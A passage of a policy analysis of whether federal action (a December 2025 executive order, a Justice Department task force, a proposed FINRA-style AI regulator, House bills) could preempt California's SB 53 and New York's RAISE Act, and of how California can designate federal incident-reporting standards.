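Under the doctrine of preemption, federal law overrides conflicting state law. There is no federal statute on frontier AI safety to override SB 53. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and told agencies to challenge state laws that conflict with it. The order doesn't itself displace any state law, as BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains; only a court or Congress can do that.

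The order directed the Commerce Department to identify objectionable state laws by 11 March 2026, including any that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. Both instructions could apply to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but the order singled out only Colorado's law.

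On 9 January Attorney General Pam Bondi created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It may argue that the laws interfere with interstate commerce, among other grounds (CBS News, *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*). The Justice Department first intervened against a state AI law in April, when it joined xAI's challenge to Colorado's law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). In August it also backed xAI against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026).

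xAI had sued first in both cases, and neither law deals with catastrophic risk. In Colorado, the department objected to what it called ideological requirements, which SB 53 doesn't contain. The department is not known to have taken any legal action against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Nor did the threat stop other states from passing AI laws, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June.

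### One national rule or many state ones

The administration argues for a national rule because 50 sets of state rules would slow innovation and make compliance harder. Bondi's Justice Department memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), adds that compliance is hardest for start-ups. That is a weak objection to SB 53 and the RAISE Act because most of their duties apply only to large developers.

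A better argument for national control is that a catastrophe wouldn't stop at a state border, and the federal government has intelligence agencies and technical staff that no state can match. It also has stronger powers. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it. The department later lifted the restriction after informal negotiations. No official can do that under SB 53, but the episode also left developers without a published standard to follow next time.

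In a December 2025 letter to the FCC, California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general argued that the FCC has no authority over information services such as AI, and that preemption would stop states from protecting their residents. According to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025), states often receive consumer complaints first and can respond quickly to new threats.

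Consumer complaints are more useful for spotting a harmful chatbot than a dangerous unreleased model, which consumers never see. Within two weeks of OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, 15 attorneys general had told the company to preserve evidence, which supports the states' claim that they can act quickly. A national law could keep that speed by setting one standard and letting state attorneys general enforce it alongside a federal agency such as the FTC, which is already questioning developers.

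### A regulator paid for by the industry

The administration has also considered a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the body would assess the safety of AI models with industry input. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, which would put the body under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

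The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argued in September that a FINRA-style body could suit AI, which moves faster than ordinary federal rulemaking. Officials circulated a draft executive order to create the body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the effort had stalled.

Thomas supports the idea but thinks Congress would have to pass a law to make membership compulsory and the rules binding. Until then, the president could sponsor a voluntary version and give companies that follow its standards preference for federal contracts. This version would not displace SB 53. If membership became compulsory, the rules could go well beyond SB 53, because Thomas's design would require even models for internal use to pass safety evaluations.

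### Bills in Congress

Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In 2025 it dropped a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them, and that November 36 attorneys general from both parties opposed another attempt to block them. The White House tried again in March 2026 with a legislative plan that began with keeping states out of AI regulation (Kim, 2026, *The White House has a plan for AI regulation*).

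In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise in the House. Their draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

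That wording would probably suspend the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It might not affect California's suit against OpenAI, since the Unfair Competition Law applies to every business, not just AI companies. But OpenAI could argue that an order controlling how it tests models would have the same effect as a banned law.

The Democrats' victory in November makes Congress less likely to pass a bill that only blocks state AI laws without adding federal rules. But Londono (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that stricter regulation would have to survive a presidential veto, and sees this as an opening for light federal rules. A deal could also pair stronger federal duties with limits on the states. The outgoing Congress's unfinished bills lapse in early January, so sponsors will have to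 reintroduce them.

A federal law wouldn't settle the First Amendment question, because the same limits apply to Congress. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a House bill that would have the FTC set disclosure rules for training data, could face much the same objections as AB 2013.

### Federal rules that the states would accept

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both allow incident reporting under a comparable federal standard. In California, Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as such a standard if it is intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead of California's.

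Designation differs from preemption because the state decides whether the federal rule is good enough. If the FCC adopted a weak standard, Cal OES could decline to designate it, and the FCC would have to persuade a court that its rule overrode California's. Cal OES must withdraw a designation if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions.

The substitution covers only incident reporting, so developers would still have to publish frameworks and follow them. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it also violates SB 53, so Bonta could seek a penalty for a missed federal report even if federal authorities took no action.
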